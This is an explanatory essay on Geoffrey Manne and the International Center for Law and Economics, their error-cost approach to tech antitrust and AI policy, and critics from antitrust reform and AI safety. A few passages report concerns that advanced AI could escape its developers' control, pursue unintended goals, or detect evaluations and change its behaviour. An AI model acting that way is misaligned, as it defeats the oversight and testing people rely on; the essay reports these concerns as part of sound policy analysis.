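# Critics of Geoffrey Manne and the International Center for Law and Economics on tech antitrust and AI policy

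## What Manne argues and who objects

Geoffrey Manne is an American lawyer who writes about antitrust, the law on monopolies, cartels and mergers. In 2009 he founded the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research and policy centre in Portland, Oregon, and he still leads it. He argues that antitrust enforcers should intervene against technology companies only when they have evidence of actual harm, and he and his colleagues now make much the same argument about artificial intelligence. Three groups object. Antitrust reformers believe that a few large firms are taking control of AI markets, watchdog organisations distrust research that corporations help to pay for, and advocates of AI safety think that waiting for harm is too dangerous.

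### Manne and ICLE

Before moving into policy work, Manne worked in antitrust law at the firm Latham & Watkins and taught at Lewis & Clark Law School from 2003 to 2006. He then joined Microsoft's legal department to run a programme for academics in law and economics, the field that studies legal rules by their economic effects. The biography that ICLE (2022) gave to a House of Representatives committee lists him at Microsoft from 2006 to 2009, but ICANNWiki's *Geoffrey Manne* gives October 2008 as the date he left for LECG, an economics consulting firm. ICLE's *Geoffrey A. Manne* also lists the LECG job, without dates.

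Much of his work since then has gone to people who are about to decide something. He has testified before Congress, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. He also co-founded Truth on the Market, the blog where he and his ICLE colleagues publish most of their replies to critics. When the FTC won a case against the chip designer Qualcomm over its patent licensing, ICLE and twelve law-and-economics scholars filed a brief asking the appeals court to overturn the ruling, with Manne as an author, as Truth on the Market reported. The appeals court did overturn it, unanimously, in 2020, a decision that Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, welcomed. (Joshua Wright, a former FTC commissioner, has written with Manne for years.)

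ICLE describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan. The legal news service Law360 called it "a right-leaning think tank" in a passage ICLE reprinted on its site as *Geoff Manne on the Google Search Antitrust Case*. Both descriptions can be true, since a centre can lean right on regulation without working for a party.

### Consumer welfare and the cost of mistakes

American courts decide antitrust disputes largely by the consumer welfare standard, which judges a firm's conduct by its effect on consumers through price, quality, output and innovation. Under this standard, a company may grow enormous and drive its rivals out of business as long as consumers do not end up worse off. Manne (2020), in *Error Costs in Digital Markets*, starts from this standard and asks what a court should do when it cannot tell whether consumers will be worse off, which he thinks is usually the case.

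His answer is the error-cost framework, a method of choosing legal rules by comparing the expected cost of condemning harmless conduct (a false positive) with that of failing to stop harmful conduct (a false negative). Manne adds the administrative costs of trials, evidence and compliance. A good rule keeps the total as low as possible, which means tolerating some mistakes of both kinds.

The economists Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick had used this approach in 1979 for a single problem, predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out a rival). Five years later Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at Chicago and later a federal judge, extended it to all of antitrust in *The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook 1984). He starts from how little people understand about why business practices work. Firms try dozens of practices, most fail, and the ones that succeed are often in use for years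 before anyone can explain them. Meanwhile, competitors who lose business sue. A judge who sees a ruined competitor and an unfamiliar contract, and hears no convincing explanation for the contract, is tempted to ban it.

Easterbrook argued that most cooperation in business is beneficial, so a practice that a court does not understand is probably harmless and judges should resist condemning it. He also thought that wrongly condemning a useful practice does more lasting harm than wrongly tolerating a monopoly. A monopoly's high prices attract competitors, so the harm shrinks with time, but precedent forbids a condemned practice to every other firm, and nothing automatic brings it back. "[T]he economic system corrects monopoly more readily than it corrects judicial errors", he wrote, though he admitted that the market's correction "may be a long time coming". He added that losing a useful practice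 can do more damage than a monopoly does, because the practice can cut the cost of every unit a firm makes, while a monopoly does harm only through the units it holds back.

He gave a numerical example about tying, where a firm sells one product only to customers who also take another. If 5 per cent of tying arrangements are harmful and courts get 10 per cent of cases wrong, then out of 1,000 arrangements, courts catch 45 of the 50 harmful ones but also condemn 95 of the 950 good ones. Even fairly accurate courts can condemn more good arrangements than harmful ones, because good ones are so much more common.

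In his summary of the article, Truth on the Market's *‘The Limits of Antitrust’ by Frank Easterbrook*, Manne picks out two ideas: that the law should minimise the total cost of mistakes and administration, and that it should excuse conduct when in doubt. Several of the critics accept the first idea but not the second.

### The rule in symbols

Let p be the chance that some conduct is harmful, N the cost of a false negative and F the cost of a false positive. A court that leaves the conduct alone faces an expected loss of p times N. A court that condemns it faces an expected loss of (1 − p) times F. So it should intervene only when

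pN > (1 − p)F

This follows from Wright and Mungan's equation for expected error costs if the court's only options are to condemn or not condemn. Hylton (2009), in *Section 2 Symposium*, a contribution to Truth on the Market, states the principle as choosing the legal standard that minimises the total expected cost of errors.

Suppose conduct has a one-in-five chance of being harmful (p = 0.2) and a false positive causes a loss of 10. If a false negative (N) also causes a loss of 10, the expected loss is 2 from holding back and 8 from intervening, so the court should hold back. If N is 50, the expected losses are 10 and 8, so the court should intervene, even though the conduct is no more likely to be harmful. A small change in p can also reverse the result. If p falls to 0.15 and N stays at 50, the expected losses are 7.5 and 8.5, and the court should hold back again.

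Under the same rule, a court should intervene when p is greater than F/(N + F). If both mistakes cost the same, that threshold is one half, the ordinary "more likely than not" test of American civil trials. If a false positive costs three times as much as a false negative, it is three quarters. Wright and Mungan prove a fuller version, in which the court sees evidence of varying strength and must choose how strong it has to be to condemn. They conclude that antitrust plaintiffs should face a tougher test than "more likely than not", provided that false positives cost more and that harmless defendants are at least as common as harmful ones. The proof assumes Easterbrook's ranking of the costs, which they defend separately and more tentatively because they acknowledge that direct evidence on the relative costs is scarce.

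So the disputes are about what values to put in. Manne thinks that F is especially large where firms innovate and that courts are especially likely to err there. In *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* (2010), Manne and Wright argue from history that economists tend to explain a new business practice as monopoly at first, that courts react with similar hostility, and that a better explanation arrives later. Wright and Mungan's example is the ban on manufacturers setting minimum retail prices. The Supreme Court imposed the ban in 1911 and did not lift it until 2007.

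Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, accepts decision theory as a neutral tool but argues that conservatives have biased it with mistaken assumptions. He points to cases in which competitors took longer to arrive than Easterbrook supposed. Gavil and Salop, in *Probability, Presumptions and Evidentiary Burdens in Antitrust Analysis*, use the same theory and find an excessive risk of false negatives where dominant firms exclude their rivals. A contributor to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks Easterbrook's general prescription is sound but would adjust Easterbrook's view of the relative harms.

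A few examples of slow courts and slow markets can't show which is slower on average. Manne concedes that evidence for Easterbrook's presumption "is not easy to come by", and that for novel conduct the probabilities are almost never known. He adds that evidence for the opposite presumption is just as unavailable, and treats the lack of evidence on both sides as a reason for restraint. That last step seems the weakest, because ignorance about p, N and F does not by itself favour either side of the inequality. The preference for restraint has to come from Easterbrook's theory about which mistakes correct themselves.

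The same is true of the demand for evidence of actual harm. In *Requested Statement on Antitrust in Digital Markets* (2020), a submission to a House antitrust subcommittee that he signed himself, Manne asked that any change to the law rest on "an empirical demonstration of harms", weighed against the good conduct the change would deter. The inequality does not require such a demonstration, and in the second example above a 20 per cent chance of harm was enough. Manne supports his demand by adding that unfamiliar conduct is usually benign, that the harm from tolerating it fades, and that the harm from condemning it spreads through precedent. Someone who doubts those claims can use his arithmetic to argue for acting early.

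Manne supports some enforcement. In the same statement he said that agencies should apply current law when they can identify harm and explain their decisions, including decisions not to sue, and that Congress might fund them to collect better data. He and his colleague Kristian Stout had also argued for letting more plaintiffs sue in some cases about platforms that serve two groups of customers.

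### From search engines to AI

Manne worked out much of this on search engines and online shops. He told the House subcommittee that Google and Amazon compete directly in search, because more than two thirds of product searches take place on Amazon, and that a market limited to "general search engines" is out of date. AI also has new products, unsettled boundaries between them, and practices that look strange from outside. *The Archives*, Manne's page on Truth on the Market, covers the Google search case, Amazon's suit against Perplexity over an AI agent that browses the web for its user, and the hiring of AI researchers. In *Gotta Catch ’Em All?*, the post on hiring, he disputes a working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian, who argue that large firms sometimes hire scarce AI researchers to keep them from rivals. Manne replies that their data show only that one group of software firms kept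 more skilled staff after the Supreme Court weakened their patents, and that the harm they find comes from assumptions in the model. He opens with the economist Ronald Coase's remark, which Easterbrook had also quoted in 1984, that an economist who meets a practice he does not understand "looks for a monopoly explanation". ICLE has also made filings on AI accountability, in 2023, and on AI competition, in 2024.

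His reasoning is relevant to the form of AI rules as well as their number. Ex ante rules, such as licensing or mandatory testing, apply before any harm occurs, while ex post rules, such as liability, apply afterwards. Manne argued in 2020 that detailed ex ante rules go wrong when technology changes or when nobody yet understands the conduct. He preferred the approach of antitrust courts, which decide case by case and learn as they go. He was writing about antitrust, and it is a separate question whether the same approach suits harms that a court could not remedy afterwards.

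### The critics

The neo-Brandeisians, named after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who distrusted big business, want the most sweeping changes of all the antitrust reformers. The best known are the legal scholars Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and Tim Wu. They want the law to limit concentrated private power as well as protect consumers, and they object to the consumer welfare standard, which Manne and the courts accept.

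The watchdogs ask how far readers should trust ICLE's research on technology companies when its donors include corporations with a stake in the outcome. Their concern is with the source of the arguments, so a watchdog could raise it while fully agreeing with Easterbrook.

AI safety advocates worry that advanced AI could cause very large and perhaps irreversible harms. In the inequality, their N may be enormous and may never fade, so they favour ex ante rules even where p is small or unknown. They oppose a policy of waiting, which many people besides Manne support.

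These groups disagree with one another, and the reformers also disagree among themselves. Baker, Gavil and Salop would keep the error-cost method and change the numbers, while Wu and some others would abandon the consumer welfare standard, which Manne uses to measure N and F. Suspicion of large technology firms is also bipartisan. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman under President Trump, said in January 2026 that his agency was examining acquihires, deals in which a firm hires a start-up's staff without buying the company (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026).

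The groups sometimes overlap. In *Antitrust Error Costs*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2022) attacks the framework and charges that it now survives mainly through "rent seeking by firms" that profit from weak enforcement, which is close to what the watchdogs suspect. But a safety advocate who wants a licence for every powerful model may not object to Google's size, and a neo-Brandeisian who wants to break Google up may doubt that advanced AI threatens anyone's life.

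## Whether AI markets are concentrating

Easterbrook's case for restraint depends on his claim that monopolies erode on their own. If they last, leaving one alone does much more harm than he supposed. Baker makes this objection to conservative antitrust scholars as a group and cites Manne and Wright only in a footnote. He accepts that high prices attract new competitors where entry is easy, but he sees little reason to believe that competitors arrive often enough and fast enough to make false positives the more harmful mistake.

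Baker argues that the firms defenders of self-correction cite, such as General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox, generally dominated for decades before they fell. He also cites a study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, and antitrust enforcement ended four fifths of them. Some dominant firms also block the new competitors that are supposed to erode their dominance. Microsoft protected Windows by shutting out rival web browsers and the Java programming language, and a newspaper, the Lorain Journal, tried to keep out a competitor that used radio, then a new technology.

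These cases include only firms that were caught, so they show that market power can last but not how often it does. Easterbrook could also reply that bad precedents last even longer, since the ban on minimum retail prices stood for 96 years, though Baker counts the supposed durability of precedents among the conservatives' errors. Still, eight years is twice as long as ChatGPT has existed, and a correction that slow might come after the AI industry's structure is already established.

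### An early round over Google

Manne had a similar argument over search in 2011, when he and Wright published a paper defending Google against the charge that it ranked its own services, such as maps and videos, above those of its competitors. FairSearch, a coalition of Google's competitors, replied that the paper would make Google immune from antitrust law. Manne and Wright denied this in *FairSearch's Non-Sequitur Response* (2011). They agreed that biased ranking could break the law in some circumstances, but wanted courts to judge it case by case instead of banning it in advance. They pointed out that supermarkets also promote some products over others, and that shoppers can benefit. They asked, "Where's the proof of consumer harm?" and thought the study FairSearch had relied on, which covered 32 hand-picked searches, was far too small.

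They were right about immunity, because asking an accuser for evidence does not excuse the accused. But they also wrote that harmful bias would be "exceptionally difficult to detect" even if it existed. If so, a rule that requires proof will miss much of it, and FairSearch was exaggerating a real problem.

### How incumbents might take over AI

While she chaired the FTC, Lina Khan said the country was "still reeling from the concentration that resulted from Web 2.0", the generation of platforms that includes Facebook and YouTube. She did not want to repeat the mistakes with AI. The law professor John Newman wrote in 2019 that a laissez-faire approach, favoured by scholars and adopted by courts, let potentially massive harms go unchecked. Neither Khan nor Newman named Manne in these remarks, though he is plainly one of the scholars who favour restraint in antitrust enforcement.

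The critics describe several ways that dominance in older tech markets could carry over to AI. The best known is data-network effects, a claimed loop in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and draws more users. Jonathan Kanter, who then ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned in May 2024 that such feedback could let dominant firms control AI markets, and that AI's need for computing power favours them too. The law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania wrote in *Politico* that the companies that own the big cloud computing services also dominate the making of models, either directly or through investments such as Microsoft's in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic. Distribution is another way, since a company that controls a phone or a browser can make its own assistant the default.

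Manne and four ICLE colleagues cited these statements and replied to them in a filing to the Justice Department, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024). Their counterexample on data was that Google and Meta held more of it than almost anyone, including perhaps the world's largest collection of real chats, yet OpenAI released the first hugely successful chatbot. In April 2023 ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors and Google's Bard had 19.5 million. They also cited research suggesting that extra data helps less and less, so having enough matters more than having the most. Google had overtaken Yahoo in search despite having far fewer users. They also argued that if data makes a product better, calling it a barrier to entry comes close to calling competition a barrier to entry.

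This is good evidence against the simple form of the theory, in which the firm with the most data wins. It is weaker evidence that AI markets are open. The figures date from 2023 and early 2024, and Manne and his colleagues said they could not tell whether the newcomers' success would last. Google has since caught up and now competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to make the strongest models. A critic can fairly say that Google's advantages as an incumbent eventually had an effect, while Manne can fairly say that the filing had suggested incumbents might provide strong competition for OpenAI, and that consumers gained another supplier. If one new firm has 60 per cent of visits, as the filing estimated for ChatGPT, the market is still concentrated even though its leader has changed.

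The filing's argument also relies on open models, which anyone can download and build on without paying to train a model from scratch. It quotes Susan Athey, formerly the Justice Department's chief antitrust economist, who thought that two or three good enough open models could restrain the companies that charge for theirs. That seems right, but the filing's examples of companies giving models away are Meta, Google and xAI, which are large and could stop. Anyone who downloads a free model must still pay for the computers that run it.

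### Partnerships

Manne and colleagues assessed investments in AI start-ups by whether the large company gained control. Amazon had reportedly put $4 billion into Anthropic, then valued at $18.4 billion, without getting a board seat. Microsoft's $16 million investment in the French developer Mistral was worth less than 1 per cent of the company. They argued that an investor with a minority stake and no exclusivity cannot steer the start-up, which gets money and computing power to challenge the market leader. On their account, blocking such deals would help OpenAI.

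The argument works well for Mistral but less well for OpenAI, which was Microsoft's partner and whose deal the filing did not examine alongside the others. Sitaraman and Narechania put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 49 per cent. ChatGPT is also a slightly weaker example of an outsider beating the platforms, because one of the largest platforms backed OpenAI.

Investors can also buy benefits other than control. In January 2025 FTC staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors had obtained shares of revenue, consultation rights and some exclusivity, and the developers had agreed to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. The staff worried that these terms would make it harder for the developers to switch cloud providers and would give the investors sensitive information about their partners, some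 of whom were also their competitors. The staff did not conclude that any of the deals was illegal.

The ties have since become looser and more numerous. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake of about 27 per cent and gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. A month later Microsoft and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to invest up to $15 billion between them in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Neither developer depends on a single cloud, which supports Manne's side. But the deals gave Microsoft a stake in two companies that compete with each other and with its own products, which a test for control alone would not detect.

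### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal-sized firms scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

If four chatbot makers hold 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of their market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of their squared shares, is 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100, or 4,200. That number means little until someone has defined the market by deciding which products compete with one another. Manne and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows where the boundaries of AI markets lie, and that chatbots may compete with products that do not use AI. They worry that enforcers will define markets too narrowly and find market power that doesn't exist.

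A wider market need not look less concentrated, though. Add search to the example, and let it make up 80 per cent of the combined market. Suppose the second chatbot firm also has 90 per cent of search, and a firm without a chatbot has the other 10 per cent. The second chatbot firm's share of the combined market is then

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 per cent

The remaining firms have 12, 8, 2 and 2 per cent, and the index rises to 5,992. If thousands of freelance translators and writers held the other 80 per cent instead, each with a tiny share, the index would fall to about 168. Widening the market definition can therefore raise or lower the index, depending on who owns the added products.

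Cloud computing is one layer with usable figures. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put Amazon at 30 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in mid-2025, Microsoft at 20 and Google at 13. Those three contribute 1,469 to the index and the many smaller providers add little, so cloud computing falls below the line for high concentration. This gives Manne's position some support. But the index counts Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as unrelated companies, so it misses the ties that worried the FTC's staff.

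The chip market looks more concentrated, because Nvidia dominates the supply. Manne and colleagues pointed out that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were designing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. Those chips are real competition, but they come from the same few companies whose power in the other layers of the AI industry worries critics.

### The Google Search case

The best evidence on distribution comes from a trial. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020, mainly over the contracts that made it the default search engine on iPhones and in browsers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside its results, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. He found that the contracts closed off a large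 part of the market and denied rivals the scale they needed to improve. In 2011 FairSearch had made an argument about scale that concerned ranking rather than contracts, and Manne and Wright had called it incoherent.

Manne had mainly objected to how the market was defined, which he thought should include Amazon. Mehta rejected this because a shopping site cannot answer most search queries. Other rulings in the case favoured Manne's side. Mehta found that Google had no monopoly in search advertising as a whole, where Amazon does compete. In 2023, before the trial, he had also thrown out the states' claim about how Google displayed specialised competitors such as travel sites, because the states had not shown harm to competition. That claim was the closest in the case to FairSearch's old complaint, and it failed for the reason Manne and Wright had given.

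In his September 2025 remedy ruling, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and put what Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) called "only modest limits" on its contracts for search and AI apps. Google may no longer sign exclusive deals, but it may still pay Apple to offer its search engine. It must also share some search data with competitors. Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He was reluctant to do more because investors were putting large sums into AI companies that were better placed to challenge Google than almost any search engine had been for decades. For the same reason, he extended the order to Google's AI assistant, so that the company could not use default contracts to win the market for AI assistants as well.

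This is close to error-cost reasoning, and Manne could welcome it, since a judge who had found a monopoly still showed restraint because competition might be coming. Baker could answer that Google had by then dominated search for well over a decade.

The 2024 filing cited a model by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright to warn that compulsory data sharing can weaken competition. In their model, sharing harms consumers when firms are evenly matched but helps them when one firm is far ahead. Search looks much more like the second case, since Google has about 90% of the market. It is still unknown whether sharing works in practice. The data-sharing order took effect in February 2026, but in May Google had not had to hand anything over because nobody had settled the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose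 Its Search Engine* (2026).

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience. The government wants the appeals court to make Mehta consider harsher remedies, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October, when the judges had not yet scheduled oral argument. The finding of monopoly stands unless the appeals court overturns it.

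### Hiring instead of buying

A company can also take over a competitor's capacity by hiring its people. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal have called some recent AI acquihires "de facto" mergers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, including two of its three founders, and paid a reported $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to its model. Google and Amazon made similar deals with Character and Adept. An article in ProMarket noted that all three start-ups had been building their own large language models and afterwards confined themselves to applications.

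Pittock, also writing in *ProMarket*, explains why antitrust law has trouble with the hiring of whole teams. It normally treats hiring as buying an input, like steel or electricity, and a firm that loses one engineer carries on. At a frontier AI company the research team may be nearly the whole business, so whoever hires the team has absorbed a competitor. She also thinks data and computing power are increasingly easy to buy, which counts against the critics who worry about access to them. Britain's competition authority agreed that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, because Microsoft got more than it could have got by ordinary recruiting. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been too small to put much pressure on Microsoft. Manne and colleagues had expected the deal to do little harm, and the authority's decision supported them on that point. But a dominant firm might want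 to remove a start-up while it is still too small to matter, and the clearance doesn't settle what Inflection might have become.

In Wu and Qian's working paper on hoarding, which Manne disputes, a large firm may pay to keep scarce researchers even when it has little use for them, because this protects its existing profits. In their model, society loses what those researchers would have discovered elsewhere. Choo (2026), in *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, reports that monthly net hiring at the affected software firms rose by 0.31 percentage points after the Supreme Court's patent ruling, mostly because fewer people left. If that is a share of the workforce, a firm with 1,000 skilled employees would keep about three more people each month.

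In a 2026 reply on Truth on the Market, Manne grants that the paper is more careful than many of its kind. He objects that the data show only retention, and that the model's assumptions rule out the ordinary explanation that keeping good staff is good management. Choo, who is outside the dispute, similarly argues that the change in patent law may also have altered how profitable the firms' own projects were, which would have given them an innocent reason to keep people.

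Manne seems to be right about this paper, but other work gives more support to the general worry about talent hoarding. In *Startup Acquisitions*, Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023) use a model to show that two rivals may each hire a start-up's team mainly to stop the other from getting it, even when the hire looks unprofitable on its own. The model proves that hoarding can be rational, but doesn't test whether it happens. A study of American inventors, summarised in the Becker Friedman Institute's *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone* (2023), comes closer to showing that it does. Inventors hired by established firms earned 12.6 per cent more than those hired by young firms, and their innovative output fell by 6 to 11 per cent. But inventors choose their employers, so the comparison doesn't show what the same person would have produced at a young firm.

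Google DeepMind has paid some of its British staff to do nothing for six months or more after they resign, as Futurism's *Salad Days* reported. They are idle only temporarily, and their knowledge of secret projects gives the company an ordinary reason to keep them away from rivals. The giants also still lose staff to competitors. In 2025 engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse, according to a venture capital firm's figures in Fortune (2025).

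Choo suggests a better test would compare firms that face the same rise in outside demand for their researchers but differ in how much research they can support, and check whether the less capable firms keep more people without starting more projects. Even if they do, a critic would have to show that a rival had a workable project waiting for the people who stayed.

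## The objection from AI safety

ICLE has mostly argued for waiting, but advocates of AI safety want ex ante rules because no court could undo an engineered pandemic or regain control of an AI system that had escaped its developers. In antitrust, a court order requiring a monopolist to share its data can still do some good even if it comes ten years late.

Safety advocates do not appear to have answered Manne or ICLE by name. They object to waiting as a policy, so their objection applies to Manne and his colleagues only to the extent that he and his colleagues have advocated waiting.

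### What ICLE proposed in 2023

The main text with Manne's signature is *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Stout, Albrecht and colleagues, June 2023). Manne was one of six authors, and Kristian Stout, ICLE's director of innovation policy, was listed first. The paper responded to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. It objected to the way the NTIA framed the question, arguing that the agency's definition of AI could cover virtually all software, and that a single law for language models, image generators and recommendation systems would fit none of them well. It borrowed a line from Easterbrook, who had written in 1996 that a "law of cyberspace" would be no more useful than a "law of the horse".

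They wrote that if cameras were a new invention, people could imagine countless ways to abuse them, but a general law of cameras would be absurd. The law punishes covert filming and burglary instead. They also cited the 1984 Betamax case, in which the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Sony was not liable for customers who used its video recorders to infringe copyright, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. On this view, new rules are justified only once an AI technology causes a new kind of harm, or one that existing law does not cover.

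Stout and colleagues were open to some regulation. They accepted that licensing might suit a few narrow uses, such as military weapons, and wanted safety standards for medical devices to apply whether or not a device contained AI. They also suggested that the NTIA look into strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if the developer was careful.

They briefly addressed the fear that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and rejected it as a basis for new rules because the systems of 2023 were "essentially just advanced prediction engines". They conceded that they might have to revisit this as the technology progressed.

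The analogies work well for deepfakes, which can be treated as forgery with better tools, but less well for a product whose worst misuse could kill a great many people. American law requires explosives manufacturers to get a licence before any explosion has happened.

### Who signed the later filings

A month later, Stout (2023) wrote alone, without Manne, to the White House's science office in *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics, Request for Information*. He asked for regulation that was "harm-based, rather than risk-based", with particular attention to harms that had a "significant likelihood" of occurring. This gives low priority to an unlikely disaster however bad it would be, unlike the error-cost framework, which multiplies the chance of a harm by its size.

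In March 2024 Stout, again writing alone, responded to the NTIA's request for comments on open models and called the risks of AI "largely hypothetical". He argued that if a chatbot revealed how to build a weapon, its developer would have every incentive to fix the fault. His example was Google's Gemini, which had drawn ethnically diverse American senators of the 1800s. Google soon turned the image generator off. It could do so because Gemini ran on Google's computers, whereas nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

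Later that year ICLE responded to draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology on "dual-use" models, which are useful but could also pose serious risks to security or public safety. The version on ICLE's website names no authors, but it draws on a paper in which Manne and Gus Hurwitz ask regulators to assume they might be wrong and to keep learning. ICLE still preferred rules based on observed harm, but it accepted as second best a test of marginal risk, which is how much danger a model adds beyond what other models and technologies already make possible. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation, welcomed the same draft and asked for future guidance to cover accidents and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend)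 as well as deliberate misuse.

Stout was also the only author of ICLE's March 2025 comments on the government's AI Action Plan. In October 2025 ICLE named the policy of waiting "strategic forbearance" in comments that quote Manne. Eric Fruits, Ben Sperry and Stout wrote those comments, according to an ICLE announcement (2025). They argued that a regulator who waits can still write a better rule later. They also wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating how developers design, train and test models. They wrote, without citing evidence, that safety protocols, disclosures and audits "have little correlation to safety".

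Their precedent was a 2004 law on private spaceflight that delayed passenger safety rules until 2023 unless a serious incident happened first. But passengers had to receive a written account of the risks and agree to them, and the Federal Aviation Administration kept licensing launches and enforcing safety standards for the general public. A safety advocate could welcome that as a model for AI, since most victims of an AI catastrophe would not have agreed to the risk.

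### Other answers to the same consultation

The NTIA received more than 1,440 comments in 2023. About 175 came from or on behalf of organisations, and industry supplied nearly half of those, according to the NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024).

One objection came from Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that promotes new technology. Hammond (2023), in *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, agreed with much of ICLE's case. He thought that the NTIA's definition of AI was too broad and that existing law could handle the systems of the time. But he expected much more powerful systems soon, and he wanted the few companies able to train models beyond the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, to disclose their plans and submit to outside audits. He proposed identifying those models by the computing power they required,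 and he admitted that such a threshold would eventually become outdated.

Hammond's answer exposes a gap in ICLE's answer. ICLE's complaint that "AI" is too broad a category is a good argument against a law covering all AI, but a weak one against a rule for five or six companies.

Others wanted stricter oversight. OpenAI supported licences for the most capable future models, the Center for AI Safety proposed certification before release, and the research group GovAI wanted outside audits before and after release. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) called for evaluation before and after release and for mandatory access to systems used in high-stakes areas. The group's members also admitted that evaluations could not yet give credible assurance in many settings, partly because highly capable systems were getting better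 at detecting what a test was for and changing their behaviour.

The agency published its conclusions in March 2024 in the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*. Goodman (2024) agreed with ICLE's side that certifying every AI system was impractical, and she cited ICLE's warning that licensing could delay even the correction of errors. But she disagreed on timing, recommending that federal agencies require independent evaluation of some high-risk systems, in some cases before release.

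### Why waiting might fail

Competitors may eventually erode a monopoly, as Easterbrook expected, but no similar process reduces the harm from a pandemic. If some AI harms are irreversible, the mistake of tolerating them never corrects itself, and the main reason for preferring false negatives to false positives no longer applies.

The error-cost rule then favours intervention even when harm is unlikely. Suppose the chance of harm (p) is 0.01, the loss from a false positive (F) is 10 and the loss from a false negative (N) is 10,000. The expected loss from holding back is 0.01 × 10,000, or 100, and the expected loss from intervening is 0.99 × 10, or 9.9. With these losses, the rule favours intervention whenever the chance of harm is above roughly one in a thousand.

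That calculation assumes that intervention works. A licensing scheme that removed only 5 per cent of the risk would save 5 and cost 9.9, so it would not be worth having. On these figures, a rule has to remove about a tenth of the risk to break even. ICLE's unsupported remark about audits therefore matters more than it seems to, because if audits really did nothing for safety, even a large N would not justify them.

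ICLE's argument about keeping options open has a similar weakness. Waiting preserves options only if people can undo what happens in the meantime. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock accept that early regulation can lock in bad rules, but they point out that governments need a long time to build competent institutions. If governments wait until the risks are unmistakable to start, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". Winter and Bullock propose starting with reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and the capacity to test models before release, which they expect to cost companies very little. They don't mention ICLE, and their plan is compatible with much of what Manne and Hurwitz say about regulators' need to learn.

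### What liability can deter

Manne generally prefers ex post rules, and liability is the obvious example. Liability deters harm by making companies expect to pay for it, but it deters less when the harm could exceed what a company is able to pay.

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected damage is $10 billion. The firm can lose at most $50 billion, so it expects to pay 1 per cent of that, or $0.5 billion. If a precaution costing $1 billion would remove the danger, society should want it, but the firm would save money by skipping it.

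Some AI developers are much richer than this. Google's parent company is worth well over $1 trillion, so it might be able to pay for harm of this size. But a company's value would collapse after it caused a disaster, and in the worst cases nobody would be left to sue.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has tried to strengthen liability rather than replace it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts treat the training and release of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. When a system causes a modest accident that could have been far worse, he would have courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

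In the example above, $9.5 billion of expected damage goes unpaid. If the same flaw had a 50 per cent chance of causing a modest accident instead of the disaster, punitive damages of $19 billion for that accident would make up the difference. If the chance of the modest accident were only 10 per cent, the damages would have to be $95 billion, which the firm doesn't have. So punitive damages work best when dangerous systems tend to fail in small ways first. Insurance could cover some of the rest if insurers can price a disaster that has never happened.

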